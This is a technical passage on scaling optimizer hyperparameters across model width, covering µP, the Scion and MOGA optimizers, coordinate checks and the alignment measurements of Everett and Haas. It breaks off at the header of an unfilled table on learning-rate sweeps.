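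The GPT-3 experiment is the best-known evidence for this approach, but its baseline had flaws. The same paper's test on BERT, an older language model that predicts masked words, has a cleaner baseline. The team tried 256 combinations of settings on a 13-million-parameter proxy, which used about as much compute as training the 350-million-parameter BERT-large once. The transferred settings gave BERT-large a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. Copying the proxy's settings without µP made training diverge. The proxy was shallower as well as narrower, so the result does not isolate the effect of width.

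A 211-million-parameter translation model reached a median BLEU of 26.34 with hyperparameters found by searching on a 15-million-parameter proxy, compared with 26.40 for the software library's default settings. Searching directly on the large model with the same compute allowed only three trials, and the resulting model diverged in two of three repetitions.

### Duality maps for the three norms

An optimizer can also build each update to have a fixed norm. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix. To first order, adding a matrix D to the weights changes the loss by ⟨G, D⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. The duality map returns the D with norm at most 1 that minimizes this sum.

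The 1-to-RMS norm limits each column of D to length √fan-out. ⟨G, D⟩ is a sum of one term per column, and each term is lowest when the column of D has full length and points opposite to the matching column of G. The map therefore rescales each column of G to length √fan-out and reverses its sign.

The RMS-to-infinity norm limits the length of every row of D to 1/√fan-in. By the same argument, the map rescales each row of G to that length and reverses its sign.

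The RMS-to-RMS norm limits the spectral norm of D to s = √(fan-out/fan-in). Writing G as UΣVᵀ, with singular values σ_i and singular vectors u_i and v_i, gives

⟨G, D⟩ = σ₁·(u₁ᵀDv₁) + σ₂·(u₂ᵀDv₂) + …

Each term u_iᵀDv_i is at least −s, and D = −s·UVᵀ makes them all equal to −s. This is Muon's update, scaled by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape.

Suppose the gradient is the matrix from the earlier example, with rows (4, 2, 2, 1) and (0, 1, −1, 0). The table shows each map's output with the sign reversed for easier comparison.

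| Norm | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| 1-to-RMS | (1.41, 1.26, 1.26, 1.41) | (0, 0.63, −0.63, 0) |
| RMS-to-RMS | (0.57, 0.28, 0.28, 0.14) | (0, 0.50, −0.50, 0) |
| RMS-to-infinity | (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10) | (0, 0.35, −0.35, 0) |

The second row of the gradient is less than a third as long as the first, but the RMS-to-infinity map gives both rows a length of 0.5. In an output layer, a rare token's weights therefore move as far as a common token's.

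Row and column normalization are exact and take little compute. For UVᵀ, Pethick and colleagues use the Newton–Schulz iteration, which approximates it with repeated matrix multiplications and avoids a singular value decomposition.

The output of these maps does not depend on the size of the gradient. Classical steepest descent also multiplies the update by the gradient's dual norm, which is the fastest rate at which the loss can fall per unit of movement, so its steps shrink as the gradient shrinks. In a network whose norm is the maximum over its layers, the dual norm is a sum over all the layers, so no layer can compute its update alone. Scion and Muon drop this factor, so the learning-rate schedule has to shrink their updates near a minimum.

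### The Scion algorithm

Scion, short for Stochastic Conditional Gradient with Operator Norms, applies a duality map to every layer. Its unconstrained version repeats three steps:

1. Update a running average of the gradient, d ← α·G + (1 − α)·d. In the language-model experiments α was 0.1.
2. For each layer, apply the duality map for that layer's norm to d, giving D, and multiply D by the layer's radius ρ.
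3. Add the result to the weights, W ← W + η·ρ·D.

Each step changes a layer by a norm of η·ρ, up to the error in the Newton–Schulz approximation. The matrix shapes determine all the width factors, so η and ρ don't need to change when the model widens.

The constrained version replaces the last step with

W ← (1 − η)·W + η·ρ·D

The new weights are a weighted average of the old weights and a matrix of norm ρ, so if the old weights have norm at most ρ, the new ones do too. For example, with ρ = 10 and η = 0.01, weights of norm 8 have norm at most 0.99·8 + 0.01·10 = 8.02 after one step. The weights therefore have to start with norm at most ρ. Pethick and colleagues recommend starting with norm exactly ρ, using semi-orthogonal hidden matrices and random columns or rows rescaled to the right length.

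The constrained version is the unconstrained one with weight decay. If an unconstrained run uses η = 0.01, a radius of 1 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999 and adds 0.01·D, which is the constrained update with learning rate 0.001 and radius 10. In their review of training methods, Pethick and colleagues conclude that the two settings have swapped roles. Weight decay determines how far the weights move toward the limit at each step, and the ratio of the learning rate to the weight decay determines where the limit is.

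The radii are additional settings to tune. For a language model, Pethick and colleagues used a radius of 50 for hidden layers and 3,000 for the output layer. They chose the radii on a small proxy model and report that this works even before the learning rate is right. The values depend heavily on the task. They were 3 and 10 for a three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare, and 1 and 1,024 for a small image classifier. A developer can expect to reuse radii across widths of one architecture but not across architectures.

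Scion also needs less memory than Adam, which stores two running averages for every weight. The duality map's output doesn't depend on the scale of its input, so the program can add each new gradient to a running total, apply the map to that total, and then multiply the total by 1 − α. One buffer then holds both the gradient and its average. Training code normally resets this buffer to zero at every step, and leaving that reset in place removes the momentum without raising an error.

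### Does Scion's learning rate transfer?

In the main test, Pethick and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers with 64 million to 1 billion parameters, varying only the width. Each run used about 2.7 billion tokens of web text, with a constant learning rate followed by a linear decay over the last 28.5% of the steps. The best learning rate stayed the same across widths for both versions of Scion but shifted for Adam and Muon.

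Muon's shift may have come from the embedding and output layers, which the Muon baseline trained using AdamW without µP's scaling, so the shift does not establish that orthogonalized updates transfer badly. Retuning removed most of Scion's advantage. At the largest width, Muon reached a validation loss of 2.988 with its own best learning rate, compared with 2.984 for unconstrained Scion.

The team then used the best configuration from a 124-million-parameter proxy to train a model with 3 billion parameters, a width of 2,560 and 36 layers. Unconstrained Scion reached a validation loss of 2.882 and constrained Scion 2.890, compared with 2.909 for Muon and 3.024 for Adam. This test changed depth as well as width, and it included no learning-rate sweep at the larger size, so it cannot show whether the transferred rate was the best one.

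Two smaller experiments varied the norms. In three-layer transformers with widths up to 4,096, the best learning rate transferred across widths whether the embedding layer used column normalization, orthogonalization or sign updates. In an image classifier, it transferred with all three candidate norms for the output layer. This is expected if the output dimension stays fixed, since the norms then differ by factors that do not depend on width. The classifier experiment supports transfer, but it is not evidence for preferring the RMS-to-infinity norm.

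### MOGA: normalizing rows or columns in every layer

*On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* proposes an optimizer called MOGA (Matrix Operator Geometry Aware), which avoids orthogonalization. Its main version normalizes the rows of hidden matrices as well, using the p-mean-to-infinity norm. If g is a row of the averaged gradient, each entry of the corresponding update row is

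−η · fan-in^(−1/p) · sign(g_j)·|g_j|^(p−1) / ‖g‖_p^(p−1)

The exponent p determines how strongly the update favors weights with large gradients. For the row (4, 2, 2, 1), leaving out −η, the formula gives:

- p = 1: (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), a sign update divided by the fan-in, as µP prescribes for Adam.
- p = 2: (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10), the duality map for the RMS-to-infinity norm.
- p = 3: (0.54, 0.13, 0.13, 0.03), which concentrates on the largest entry.

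The width rule consists only of the factor fan-in^(−1/p), and the developer tunes a single η. A second version normalizes columns and multiplies them by fan-out^(1/q)/fan-in, where q is the exponent of the output norm. Biases and normalization gains receive sign updates with no width factor.

Xu, Li and Lu tested transfer on GPT-2 models with widths from 768 to 1,600, training each on 3 billion tokens with p = 1.5, 2 and 3. Models of all sizes did best at nearly the same peak learning rate, but the test is too coarse to confirm the width rule. Between these widths, the factor fan-in^(−1/p) changes only 1.6-fold for p = 1.5, 1.4-fold for p = 2 and 1.3-fold for p = 3, while neighboring learning rates in the sweep were 2 or 2.5 times apart. An optimizer without the width factor could have passed the same test. The number of parameters rose twelvefold, from 124 million to 1.5 billion, but width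 accounts for only about a fourfold increase, and additional layers account for the rest.

They also compared the p = 2 version with AdamW and Muon on GPT-2 Small and a 130-million-parameter LLaMA model. They used two training budgets, one and eight times the amount of text that a 2022 scaling study had found most efficient for models of that size. They reported the results as loss curves, without final values.

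| Model | Standard budget | Eight times the standard budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | MOGA between Muon and AdamW | MOGA close to Muon, both ahead of AdamW |
| LLaMA, 130 million parameters | MOGA close to Muon, both well ahead of AdamW | MOGA best |

Xu, Li and Lu expect MOGA to overtake Muon on GPT-2 Small in longer runs because MOGA's loss was falling more steeply at the end, but they are extrapolating from one curve. The comparison does show that row normalization, which takes much less computation than orthogonalization, can compete with Muon at this scale.

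On both models, the sweeps covered peak learning rates of 0.0004 to 0.004 for Muon and 0.004 to 0.04 for MOGA. For AdamW, they covered 0.00008 to 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small and 0.00004 to 0.0004 on the LLaMA model. At width 768, MOGA's factor of 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 turns a rate of 0.004 into an update with rows of length 0.00014, so its higher rates do not mean larger steps.

### Choosing between the two approaches

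Rescaling Adam's learning rates adds no computation and lets developers keep an optimizer whose behavior they know. It has also been tested at larger scale, including on a 6.7-billion-parameter model whose hyperparameters were tuned on a model one sixteenth as wide. However, the 1/n rule depends on the structure of Adam's updates, so a developer who switches to another optimizer needs a new derivation.

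Normalizing each update removes this dependence, because the norm is known before training starts. Orthogonalizing the hidden-layer updates requires extra matrix multiplications. The published width sweeps only go up to about a billion parameters.

The GPT-3 search covered six settings, and Scion has a similar number to tune, with a learning rate, an averaging constant and at least two radii. Even with a single learning rate for all widths, the balance between layers has to be tuned on the proxy model.

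A developer with a well-tested AdamW recipe therefore has little reason to change optimizers just to make the learning rate transfer. Training speed and memory are stronger reasons to use Scion or MOGA.

### Details that can break the transfer

Under µP, the output layer's gradients do not shrink with width, but those in the embedding and hidden layers do. Adam's constant ε weakens updates more as gradients shrink, so dividing ε by the width ratio r in these layers keeps its effect constant. This assumes that the program adds ε after taking the square root. If it adds ε inside the root, as in the formula that Xu, Li and Lu give for RMSprop, a close relative of Adam, then ε = 10⁻⁸ sets a floor of 10⁻⁴ on the denominator. Gradient entries well below 10⁻⁴ would then hardly move the weights, and ε would have to shrink as 1/n² to keep its effect constant.

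A transformer splits each hidden vector among several attention heads. µP divides each head's dot products by the head size d because training correlates the query and key vectors, which makes their dot products grow in proportion to d. If a wider model has more heads of the same size, as in the experiments of Pethick and colleagues with heads of size 128, the divisor can stay the same. If the heads grow, the divisor has to grow in proportion to d. Xu, Li and Lu derive the same rule for row normalization from a worst-case bound, since the dot product of two vectors of length d with entries of magnitude at most 1 cannot exceed d.

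When the embedding and output layers share a weight matrix, Adam's learning rate should stay constant with width n for the embedding but shrink as 1/n for the output layer. The solution is to keep the matrix at the embedding's scale, train it at the embedding's rate, and multiply the logits by a constant divided by n. The effective initial output weights and their updates then both shrink as 1/n. Scion's language-model runs use such a multiplier to set the output radius of their shared matrix. Xu, Li and Lu also train their shared matrix at the embedding's rate, but they mention no multiplier on the logits. Without one, the largest change in a logit from a sign update would grow in proportion to width.

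A matrix follows the embedding rule if its fan-out grows with the model but its fan-in stays fixed. Token embeddings have the vocabulary size as their fan-in, position embeddings have the context length, and a bias behaves like a matrix with a fan-in of 1. A matrix whose fan-in grows while its fan-out stays fixed follows the output rule, even in the middle of the network. The query, key and value projections are an example if the developer widens the hidden vectors but keeps both the number and the size of the attention heads.

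A fixed input dimension can also exceed the width of the proxy. For example, 32 × 32 color images have 3,072 input values. A semi-orthogonal first layer scaled by √(fan-out/fan-in) turns a typical input of RMS 1 into a hidden vector of RMS 0.29 at width 256, 0.58 at width 1,024, and 1 at width 3,072. Pethick and colleagues instead scale this layer by max(1, √(fan-out/fan-in)) to keep the RMS at 1 at every width.

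A developer who trains hidden matrices with Muon and the rest with Adam has to combine µP's rules for Adam with a constant learning rate for Muon, scaled by √(fan-out/fan-in). Xu, Li and Lu give the inverse of this factor in their discussion of Muon. The inverted factor is 4 times too small for one of the two feed-forward matrices and 4 times too large for the other. The error is the same at every width, so it would distort the balance between layers but would not make the best learning rate change with width.

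A competing rule from large-scale practice sets Muon's learning rate to AdamW's times √max(fan-in, fan-out). As the width n grows, Muon's rate for hidden layers shrinks as 1/√n if AdamW's shrinks as 1/n, but grows as √n if the developer keeps AdamW's constant. Going from width 256 to 4,096 therefore divides Muon's rate by 4 in the first case and multiplies it by 4 in the second.

### A worked example from width 256 to 4,096

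The small transformer in this example has a vocabulary of 50,304, a width of 256, four attention heads of size 64 and a feed-forward block with 1,024 hidden units. According to *Tensor Programs V*, width 256 is roughly the smallest that gives reliable transfer in language models. The wider model has a width of 4,096, 64 heads of size 64 and 16,384 feed-forward units, with separate embedding and output matrices.

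Suppose a search on the proxy selects an Adam learning rate of 0.001. With a base width of 256, r is 16. The last column shows the largest norm that Adam's first update can have. For the embedding, this norm equals the learning rate, and for the other matrices it equals the learning rate times the fan-in.

| Layer | Initial standard deviation, 256 → 4,096 | Learning rate, 256 → 4,096 | Largest update norm at both widths |
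|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 → 1 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Attention, n × n | 0.0625 → 0.0156 | 0.001 → 0.0000625 | 0.256 |
| Feed-forward, n to 4n | 0.0625 → 0.0156 | 0.001 → 0.0000625 | 0.256 |
| Feed-forward, 4n to n | 0.0313 → 0.0078 | 0.001 → 0.0000625 | 1.024 |
| Output | 0.0625 → 0.0039 | 0.001 → 0.0000625 | 0.256 |

Biases and normalization gains keep the proxy's initial values and its learning rate of 0.001. If the proxy uses an ε of 10⁻⁸, added outside the square root, the wider model uses 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ for every layer except the output, where ε stays at 10⁻⁸. The initial output weights have an RMS-to-infinity norm of about 16 at both widths. Under standard parameterization, this norm would rise to 64 in the wider model, and the largest change in a logit from Adam's first step would rise from 0.256 to 4.096.

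Two variations change only a few numbers. If the wider model kept four heads, each would have size 1,024, and the attention divisor would rise from 8 to 128 rather than to 32, the usual square root of the head size. If the model used one matrix for both embedding and output, the developer would train that matrix at a learning rate of 0.001 and multiply the logits by 1/16 at width 256 and by 1/256 at width 4,096.

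With Scion, the learning rate and radii keep their values from the proxy search, and the duality maps adjust to the new shapes. Before multiplication by the learning rate and radius, each column of the embedding update has length 16 in the proxy and 64 in the wider model. The length of each row of an RMS-to-infinity update to the output layer falls from 1/16 to 1/64. At both widths, the factor is 1 for the attention matrices, and the factors are 2 and 0.5 for the feed-forward matrices. A developer using Muon with Adam would keep Muon's learning rate the same, keep Adam's at 0.001 for the embedding, and lower Adam's to 0.0000625 for the output layer.

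The update norms in the table are exact for the embedding and output layers but only upper limits for the hidden matrices. A hidden update reaches its limit if its signs form a rank-one pattern. If the signs were random, the norm of the attention update would be about 0.032 at width 256 and 0.008 at width 4,096, so the wider model's hidden updates would be four times too small. The developer can find out which case applies only by measuring the updates during training.

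## Checking the size of updates during training

A scaling rule can fail because its theory does not fit the architecture, or because someone forgot to rescale a matrix. Both problems usually show up within a few steps at modest widths, so a developer can check for them before paying for a large run.

### The coordinate check

*Tensor Programs V* compares implementing µP to writing gradient code by hand, where the mathematics is simple but mistakes are common. It proposes a test called the coordinate check, which tracks the typical size of the entries in every hidden vector while the width varies over a large range. A practical version has five steps:

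1. Build the model at five or six widths, each double the last, with the scaling rule in place and the same base settings.
2. Pass one fixed batch of text through each untrained model and save every layer's output, including the logits.
3. Train each model for 3 to 20 steps and pass the same batch through again.
4. For each layer, compute the RMS of the output and the RMS of its change since the start, averaged over several random initializations.
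5. Plot both against width, with logarithmic scales on both axes.

On such a plot, a quantity that grows as n^s follows a straight line of slope s. If a layer's output changes by 0.1 at width 256 and by 0.4 at width 4,096, the slope is log 4 / log 16 = ½. Under a correct rule, the slope is about 0. If the line rises, the changes will become too large in a wide enough model, and if it falls, they will shrink toward zero as width grows.

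Measuring only the size of a layer's outputs can miss that the layer is frozen. Suppose a hidden vector starts with an RMS of 1, and training moves it by 0.1 at width 256 but only by 0.006 at width 4,096, in a direction unrelated to where it started. Its new RMS is 1.005 at width 256 and 1.00002 at width 4,096. On a log-log plot against width, the output size looks flat, while the size of the change has a slope of −1.

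Under µP, the initial logits shrink as 1/√n, so a slope of −½ before training is correct, and only the change in the logits should be flat across widths. The largest change in any single logit is also worth recording, because a large change in one token's logit barely affects the RMS over a large vocabulary.

*Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026), which proposes a variant of AdamW, includes a recent example of the check. It trains a Llama-2-style model at five widths from 128 to 2,048 for 20 steps, with five random seeds, and finds that the RMS of the activations follows the same curve at every width. It cites this result as support for reusing a single learning rate at other widths. The check alone doesn't justify that, because it can reveal a wrong scaling rule, but a model trained at a tenth of the best learning rate would pass just as well.

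A failed check can predict problems in longer runs. In *DIVER-1* (2025), a model of electrical recordings from inside the skull, activation norms diverged with width under standard parameterization and stayed stable under µP, measured over five training steps at widths from 256 to 1,024. In longer runs without µP, the training loss exceeded 100 at the largest width. The paper plots the 1-norm of the activations, which should be divided by the width because a plain sum of absolute values grows in proportion to the width even in a correct model.

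Some quantities should shrink as the width n grows, even under a correct parameterization. For a network with a recurrent state, *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* predicts that certain query and key vectors have entries of size 1/√n. The paper therefore multiplies the measured sizes by √n before plotting them. The rescaled values were roughly constant across widths under its corrected version of µP, but not under standard parameterization or the original µP. The plots omit width 768, where training was unstable under every parameterization.

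Results at the smallest widths can also be misleading. Gupta and colleagues found that the feature vectors of models trained with LAMB grew with width at first and then leveled off. They point out that µP's theory holds in the limit of infinite width, so the growth stops only once the models are wide enough.

### Separating a layer's own update from its input's

A layer's output can change because its weights changed or because its input did. With W₀ for the initial weights, ΔW for the total change in the weights since then, x for the current input and Δx for the change in the input,

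change in output = ΔW·x + W₀·Δx

Moritz Haas and colleagues, in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, call the two terms effective updates and propagating updates. They recommend plotting each against width, which they call a refined coordinate check.

One of their language models shows why a layer's own contribution, ΔW·x, needs to be checked separately. They trained it with Adam under standard parameterization and scaled the single learning rate as 1/n, where n is the width. This suits hidden layers but not normalization gains. At the last normalization layer, both the outputs and their changes looked independent of width, but the changes came from the hidden layers below, and the layer's own contribution shrank as width grew. An ordinary coordinate check would have missed that the layer had nearly stopped learning.

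The refined check also works at smaller widths. In a three-layer image classifier trained with SGD, raw changes in the activations had the predicted slopes only at widths of about 4,000 and above, even after a single step, while the effective updates had them from width 64.

### Logging operator norms

Operator norms give a second check that does not depend on the choice of test batch. The developer subtracts the weights before a step from the weights after it, then measures the size of the result using the norm chosen for that layer.

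The norms for the embedding and output layers depend only on column and row RMS values, so the program can compute them exactly in one pass over each matrix.

Hidden layers need the spectral norm. Pethick and colleagues note that a full singular value decomposition takes on the order of n³ operations for an n × n matrix. Power iteration is much cheaper. Starting from a random vector v of length 1, it repeats two steps:

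u = A·v, rescaled to length 1

v = Aᵀ·u, rescaled to length 1

Each round turns v toward the direction that A stretches most, so the length of A·v approaches the spectral norm from below. Ten rounds take about 20n² multiplications, which is about 1/200 of n³ at width 4,096.

The matrix from the earlier example, with rows (4, 2, 2, 1) and (0, 1, −1, 0), has a spectral norm of 5. With v = (0, 1, 0, 0) as the starting vector, the estimate is 2.24 before the first round, 4.955 after it and 4.9997 after the second. Multiplying the spectral norm by √(fan-in/fan-out) = √2 gives the RMS-to-RMS norm of 7.07. Convergence is fast because the second singular value, 1.41, is much smaller than the first. In a matrix of random entries, the largest singular values are close together, so the estimate after a few rounds is somewhat too low.

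### Which slope points to which mistake

The table assumes a model trained with Adam under µP, with a base width n₀ and a width ratio r = n/n₀.

| Quantity plotted against width | Slope | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Output update, RMS-to-infinity norm | +1 | Output learning rate lacks the division by r, or a shared embedding matrix lacks the multiplier on the logits |
| Hidden update, RMS-to-RMS norm | +½ to +1 | Hidden learning rate lacks the division by r |
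| Hidden update, RMS-to-RMS norm | about −½ | Signs of the update are close to random, so the 1/n rule overcorrects |
| Hidden update, RMS-to-RMS norm | 0 to −1 | Adam's ε is too large for the shrinking gradients |
| Embedding update, 1-to-RMS norm | −1 | Embedding learning rate includes a division by r that it should not have |
| Initial output weights, RMS-to-infinity norm | +½ | Output layer still has the standard initial variance |
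| Change in attention logits | +½ | Attention heads grow with width, but the divisor is still √d |

Two of the causes can make the line for hidden layers fall in the same way. To tell them apart, the developer can divide the RMS entry of the update by the layer's learning rate. If this ratio falls as the model widens, ε is probably responsible. If it stays constant while the norm falls, the entries have the right size but less shared structure.

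A slope measured at practical widths may not continue at larger ones. Haas and colleagues trained three-layer classifiers with SGD under standard parameterization, using one learning rate for all widths. Theory predicts that the input layer's effective update stays flat and the hidden layer's grows as n, but both measured exponents were ½ lower. The gradient reaches these layers through the output weights, and in their models the initial output weights were still much larger than the updates to them. When they set the initial output weights to zero, the predicted slopes appeared even at small widths. They estimate by extrapolation that the standard model would switch to the predicted slopes at a width of around 40 million. That width is impractical, but the same kind of switch could occur sooner in another architecture.

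### The alignment ratio

An operator norm limits how far an update can move a layer's output, but the inputs that reach the limit may never occur. The alignment ratio compares the actual movement with the limit:

alignment ratio = ‖ΔW·x‖_RMS / (‖ΔW‖_RMS→RMS · ‖x‖_RMS)

The ratio lies between 0 and 1. In the natural version for the output layer, the numerator is the infinity norm of the change in the logits and the denominator is the RMS-to-infinity norm.

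A rank-one sign update to a hidden matrix of width 1,024, with entries of ±0.001, has an operator norm of 1.024. An input of +1s and −1s that matches the update's sign pattern in every position changes each output entry by 1.024. If the input is unrelated to the pattern, their inner product is only about √1,024 = 32, so each output entry changes by about 0.032 and the alignment ratio is about 0.03. An input that matches the pattern in 55% of its positions changes each output entry by 0.102, a ratio of 0.1.

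Now widen the model to 4,096 and divide the learning rate by 4, as µP prescribes:

| Input | Movement at 1,024 | Movement at 4,096 | Ratio at 1,024 | Ratio at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches everywhere | 1.024 | 1.024 | 1 | 1 |
| Matches in 55% of positions | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unrelated | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.016 |

The norm of the update is 1.024 at both widths in every row. A low ratio doesn't harm transfer if it is equally low at every width, because tuning the learning rate on the proxy compensates for it. Transfer gets worse when the ratio changes with width, as in the last row.

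During training, the spectral norm of an update and the resulting change in the activations can scale differently with width. Haas and colleagues trained three-layer image classifiers with Adam and found that the spectral norms of the updates grew with width as predicted, but the changes in the activations did not follow the prediction below a width of about 8,192. Large updates to the input layer had rotated the hidden vectors in the narrower models. Logging both the norm and the change in activations is therefore safer than logging either alone.

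### Everett and colleagues' 2024 study

µP's learning rates assume that updates stay aligned with the vectors they multiply. Everett and colleagues tested this assumption in 2024, in a study that covered tens of thousands of training runs. They trained transformers with eight blocks at fourteen widths from 128 to 16,384, which gave models of 9.9 million to 26.8 billion parameters. Attention heads had a fixed size of 128, so wider models had more heads. Each main run lasted 50,000 steps without weight decay, on batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens from a web-text dataset. That is about 6.6 billion tokens, or one token for every four parameters of the largest model, so the largest models were far from fully trained.

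The study combined three optimizers with four parameterizations. The optimizers were SGD with momentum, Adam, and Adam with each update multiplied by the size of the weights, as a stand-in for Adafactor. The parameterizations were standard, neural tangent, µP and mean-field, which differ in their initial weights and in constant multipliers on the layers. With exact arithmetic and matching learning rates, standard and neural tangent parameterization describe the same model, and so do µP and mean-field. The two pairs differ only in the output layer, where µP and mean-field start with logits that shrink as 1/√n.

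### What it assumed and what it measured

The argument for µP's small output weights depends on the assumption that training moves the hidden vector along those weights, which would make the product W₀·Δx at the output layer grow with width under the standard initialization. Everett and colleagues assumed instead that the change in the hidden vector is unrelated to the initial output weights, which would keep the product about the same size at every width. Under their assumption, standard parameterization can learn features at every width if each layer has a suitable learning rate.

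Their measure of alignment was a logarithm, which they called the log alignment ratio:

A = log_fan-in( ‖W·x‖_RMS / (‖W‖_RMS · ‖x‖_RMS) )

Here W is the full weight matrix, not the update, and ‖W‖_RMS is the RMS of its entries. A is 0.5 for random weights and 1 when every row of W lines up with x. With a fan-in of 4,096, these values of A correspond to ratios of 64 and 4,096.

They logged A throughout training at three model sizes, with one near-optimal learning rate for all layers. It started at 0.5 everywhere. Adam and its parameter-scaled relative then produced similar patterns:

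- In the output layer, the peak was above 0.9 under µP and mean-field, and between 0.7 and 0.8 under standard and neural tangent parameterization.
- In the feed-forward layers, it never exceeded 0.8 under any parameterization.
- Under µP, the output layer's peak came early, and the value was much lower for most of training.

The SGD results were too unstable to interpret. Everett and colleagues concluded that µP's assumption of full alignment may be too cautious. Since A was similar at all three sizes, they considered their models wide enough to represent larger ones.

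This inference is shaky because constant factors affect A. If ‖W·x‖_RMS equals n/8, it grows in proportion to n, the fastest possible rate, but A is 0.70 at width 1,024 and 0.75 at width 4,096, which could be mistaken for a stable intermediate value.

The measure also mixes the updates with the initial weights. If a random matrix of width 4,096 turns an input of RMS 1 into an output of RMS 1, adding a perfectly aligned rank-one update with a spectral norm of 1 raises the output's RMS only to about 1.41, so A rises only from 0.50 to 0.54. Everett and colleagues give this as the likely reason why the output layer's peak is lower under standard parameterization.

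### Learning rates per layer

The team could not tell from the measurements which exponents to use, so it tried both extremes. For Adam under standard parameterization, the full-alignment learning rates follow µP's rule, but the initial output weights keep their larger standard size. The no-alignment rates use 1/√n where that rule uses 1/n.

They also tuned a constant factor for each of the three layer types in an 800-trial search at width 1,024, then reused those factors at every other width. The table gives the evaluation loss of the 26.8-billion-parameter models trained with Adam, each at the best base learning rate for that size.

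| Parameterization | One learning rate | Per layer, full alignment | Same, with tuned factors | Per layer, no alignment, with tuned factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.576 | **2.572** | 2.575 |
| Neural tangent | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 | 2.581 |
| µP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 | 2.590 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.630 | 2.633 | 2.638 |

Adam did best with standard parameterization, the full-alignment learning rates and tuned factors. With the same treatment, µP's loss was 0.027 higher, and a standard model with 15.3 billion parameters beat the µP model with 26.8 billion. The first column is not evidence against µP, because it combines µP's initial weights with a single learning rate, which is not the µP recipe.

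These losses do not test transfer, because the team retuned the base learning rate at each width. The best base learning rates are better evidence. With the full-alignment rates and tuned factors, they followed power laws in width, with exponents of −0.05 for standard parameterization, −0.02 for neural tangent, −0.06 for µP and 0.26 for mean-field. An exponent of −0.05 means the best rate falls by only 13% when the width grows sixteenfold. With the no-alignment rates, the exponents for the first three were between −0.58 and −0.69, so the same increase in width would lower the best rate five- to sevenfold. At 26.8 billion parameters, the 1/√n rule still gave slightly lower losses than 1/n for neural tangent parameterization and µP, but the team had retuned the base rate at that width, and a developer who copied the proxy's rate instead would do much better with 1/n.

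Everett and colleagues therefore dispute that µP is the only parameterization that allows transfer. They also argue that the GPT-3 comparison in *Tensor Programs V* favored µP, because the µP model had per-layer learning rates and multipliers tuned on a proxy, while the baseline had one learning rate and no such tuning.

Results differed for the other optimizers. For the optimizer with parameter scaling, the no-alignment rule reduces to one constant learning rate for all layers, and it beat the full-alignment rule. This optimizer reached the study's lowest loss, 2.566, with neural tangent parameterization. SGD's losses ranged from 3.31 to 4.32 and were too noisy to rank the learning-rate rules.

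Adam's ε accounted for some of the differences between parameterizations. Gradients in the hidden layers of a mean-field model shrink as 1/n^1.5, so they fall below a fixed ε sooner than in the other parameterizations. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the mean-field and neural tangent models but not the other two. Adam-atan2, which replaces the division in Adam's update with an arctangent and needs no ε, had the same effect. With these corrections, the two members of each equivalent pair performed almost identically. The remaining gap between the pairs suggests that µP's disadvantage comes from the output layer's initialization.

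### What later work found

In 2025, Haas and colleagues measured each product separately and divided by operator norms, which avoids both problems with the log alignment ratio. They trained language models of width 256 to 4,096 with AdamW under standard parameterization. Alignment between updates and inputs often fell during training, but it hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches. This supports the 1/n rule and weakens the objection that µP assumes too much. Kosson and colleagues study whether alignment depends on width in full-length runs.

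The same measurements contradict the assumption that Everett and colleagues needed for the output layer. The alignment between the change in the hidden vector and the initial output weights barely depended on width. The logits still did not blow up, which Haas and colleagues attribute to the size of the vocabulary. Under the standard initialization, the RMS-to-RMS norm of the output weights is about 1 + √(n/V), where n is the width and V is the number of outputs. With V = 32,000, as in Everett and colleagues' models, it rises only from 1.18 at width 1,024 to 1.72 at width 16,384. For an image classifier with ten classes, it rises from 11 to 41 over the same widths. In tests from 2025, Haas and colleagues found that under Everett and colleagues' rule, the best learning rate fell with width on image data but transferred approximately in their language models.

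The vocabulary argument relies on averaging over all logits. The RMS-to-infinity norm of the same initial weights is about √n for any vocabulary size, so it rises from 32 to 128 between those two widths. If training moves the hidden vector mainly along the correct token's row, that token's logit can change by an amount that grows as √n while the RMS over 32,000 logits barely changes. A developer who uses the standard initialization should therefore plot the largest logit change as well as the RMS.

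Haas and colleagues recommend µP's learning rates over a single global rate, and suggest initial output weights with standard deviation

σ = 1 / (√fan-in + fan-in/√fan-out)

This formula, which they credit to Yang and colleagues, sets the RMS-to-RMS norm to about 1 at any width. With 32,000 outputs, it gives 0.027 at width 1,024, close to the standard value of 0.031. At width 16,384 it gives 0.0046 against 0.0078, and as the width passes the vocabulary size it approaches µP's 1/n scaling. They also suspect that much of the larger initialization's advantage comes from years of tuning by people who used standard parameterization, and would disappear if µP's multipliers were tuned as thoroughly. Everett and colleagues' results only partly support this. Tuning the learning-rate factors cut µP's deficit from 0.070 to 0.027, but their search did not cover multipliers on the initial weights.

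## Testing whether the best learning rate transferred

Updates of the right size do not guarantee that the proxy's best learning rate is best for a wider model. To find out, a developer has to train models at several widths over a range of learning rates and compare final losses. This takes far more compute than a coordinate check, so the sweep usually covers only widths well below the target's, and developers can easily overinterpret the result.

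### Running and reading a sweep

The sweep varies η, the constant left in the learning rate after applying the scaling rule's width factor for each layer. Every width should get the same η values, data and schedule. The η values should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and extend past the loss minimum on both sides at every width.

The developer can then find the best η at each width and the transfer penalty, which is the loss a wide model reaches with the proxy's best η minus the lowest loss it reaches with any η. The penalty is what matters to the developer in practice, but it detects drift in the best η poorly, because near a minimum the loss rises only with the square of the error in η.

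Suppose the best learning rate η falls as 1/√n with width n, and a model's loss rises by c·d² when its learning rate is d doublings from the best value. The table gives the increase in loss from reusing the best learning rate from width 256, for a steep minimum (c = 0.02) and a flat one (c = 0.002).

| Width | Best η | Doublings off | Penalty, steep | Penalty, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
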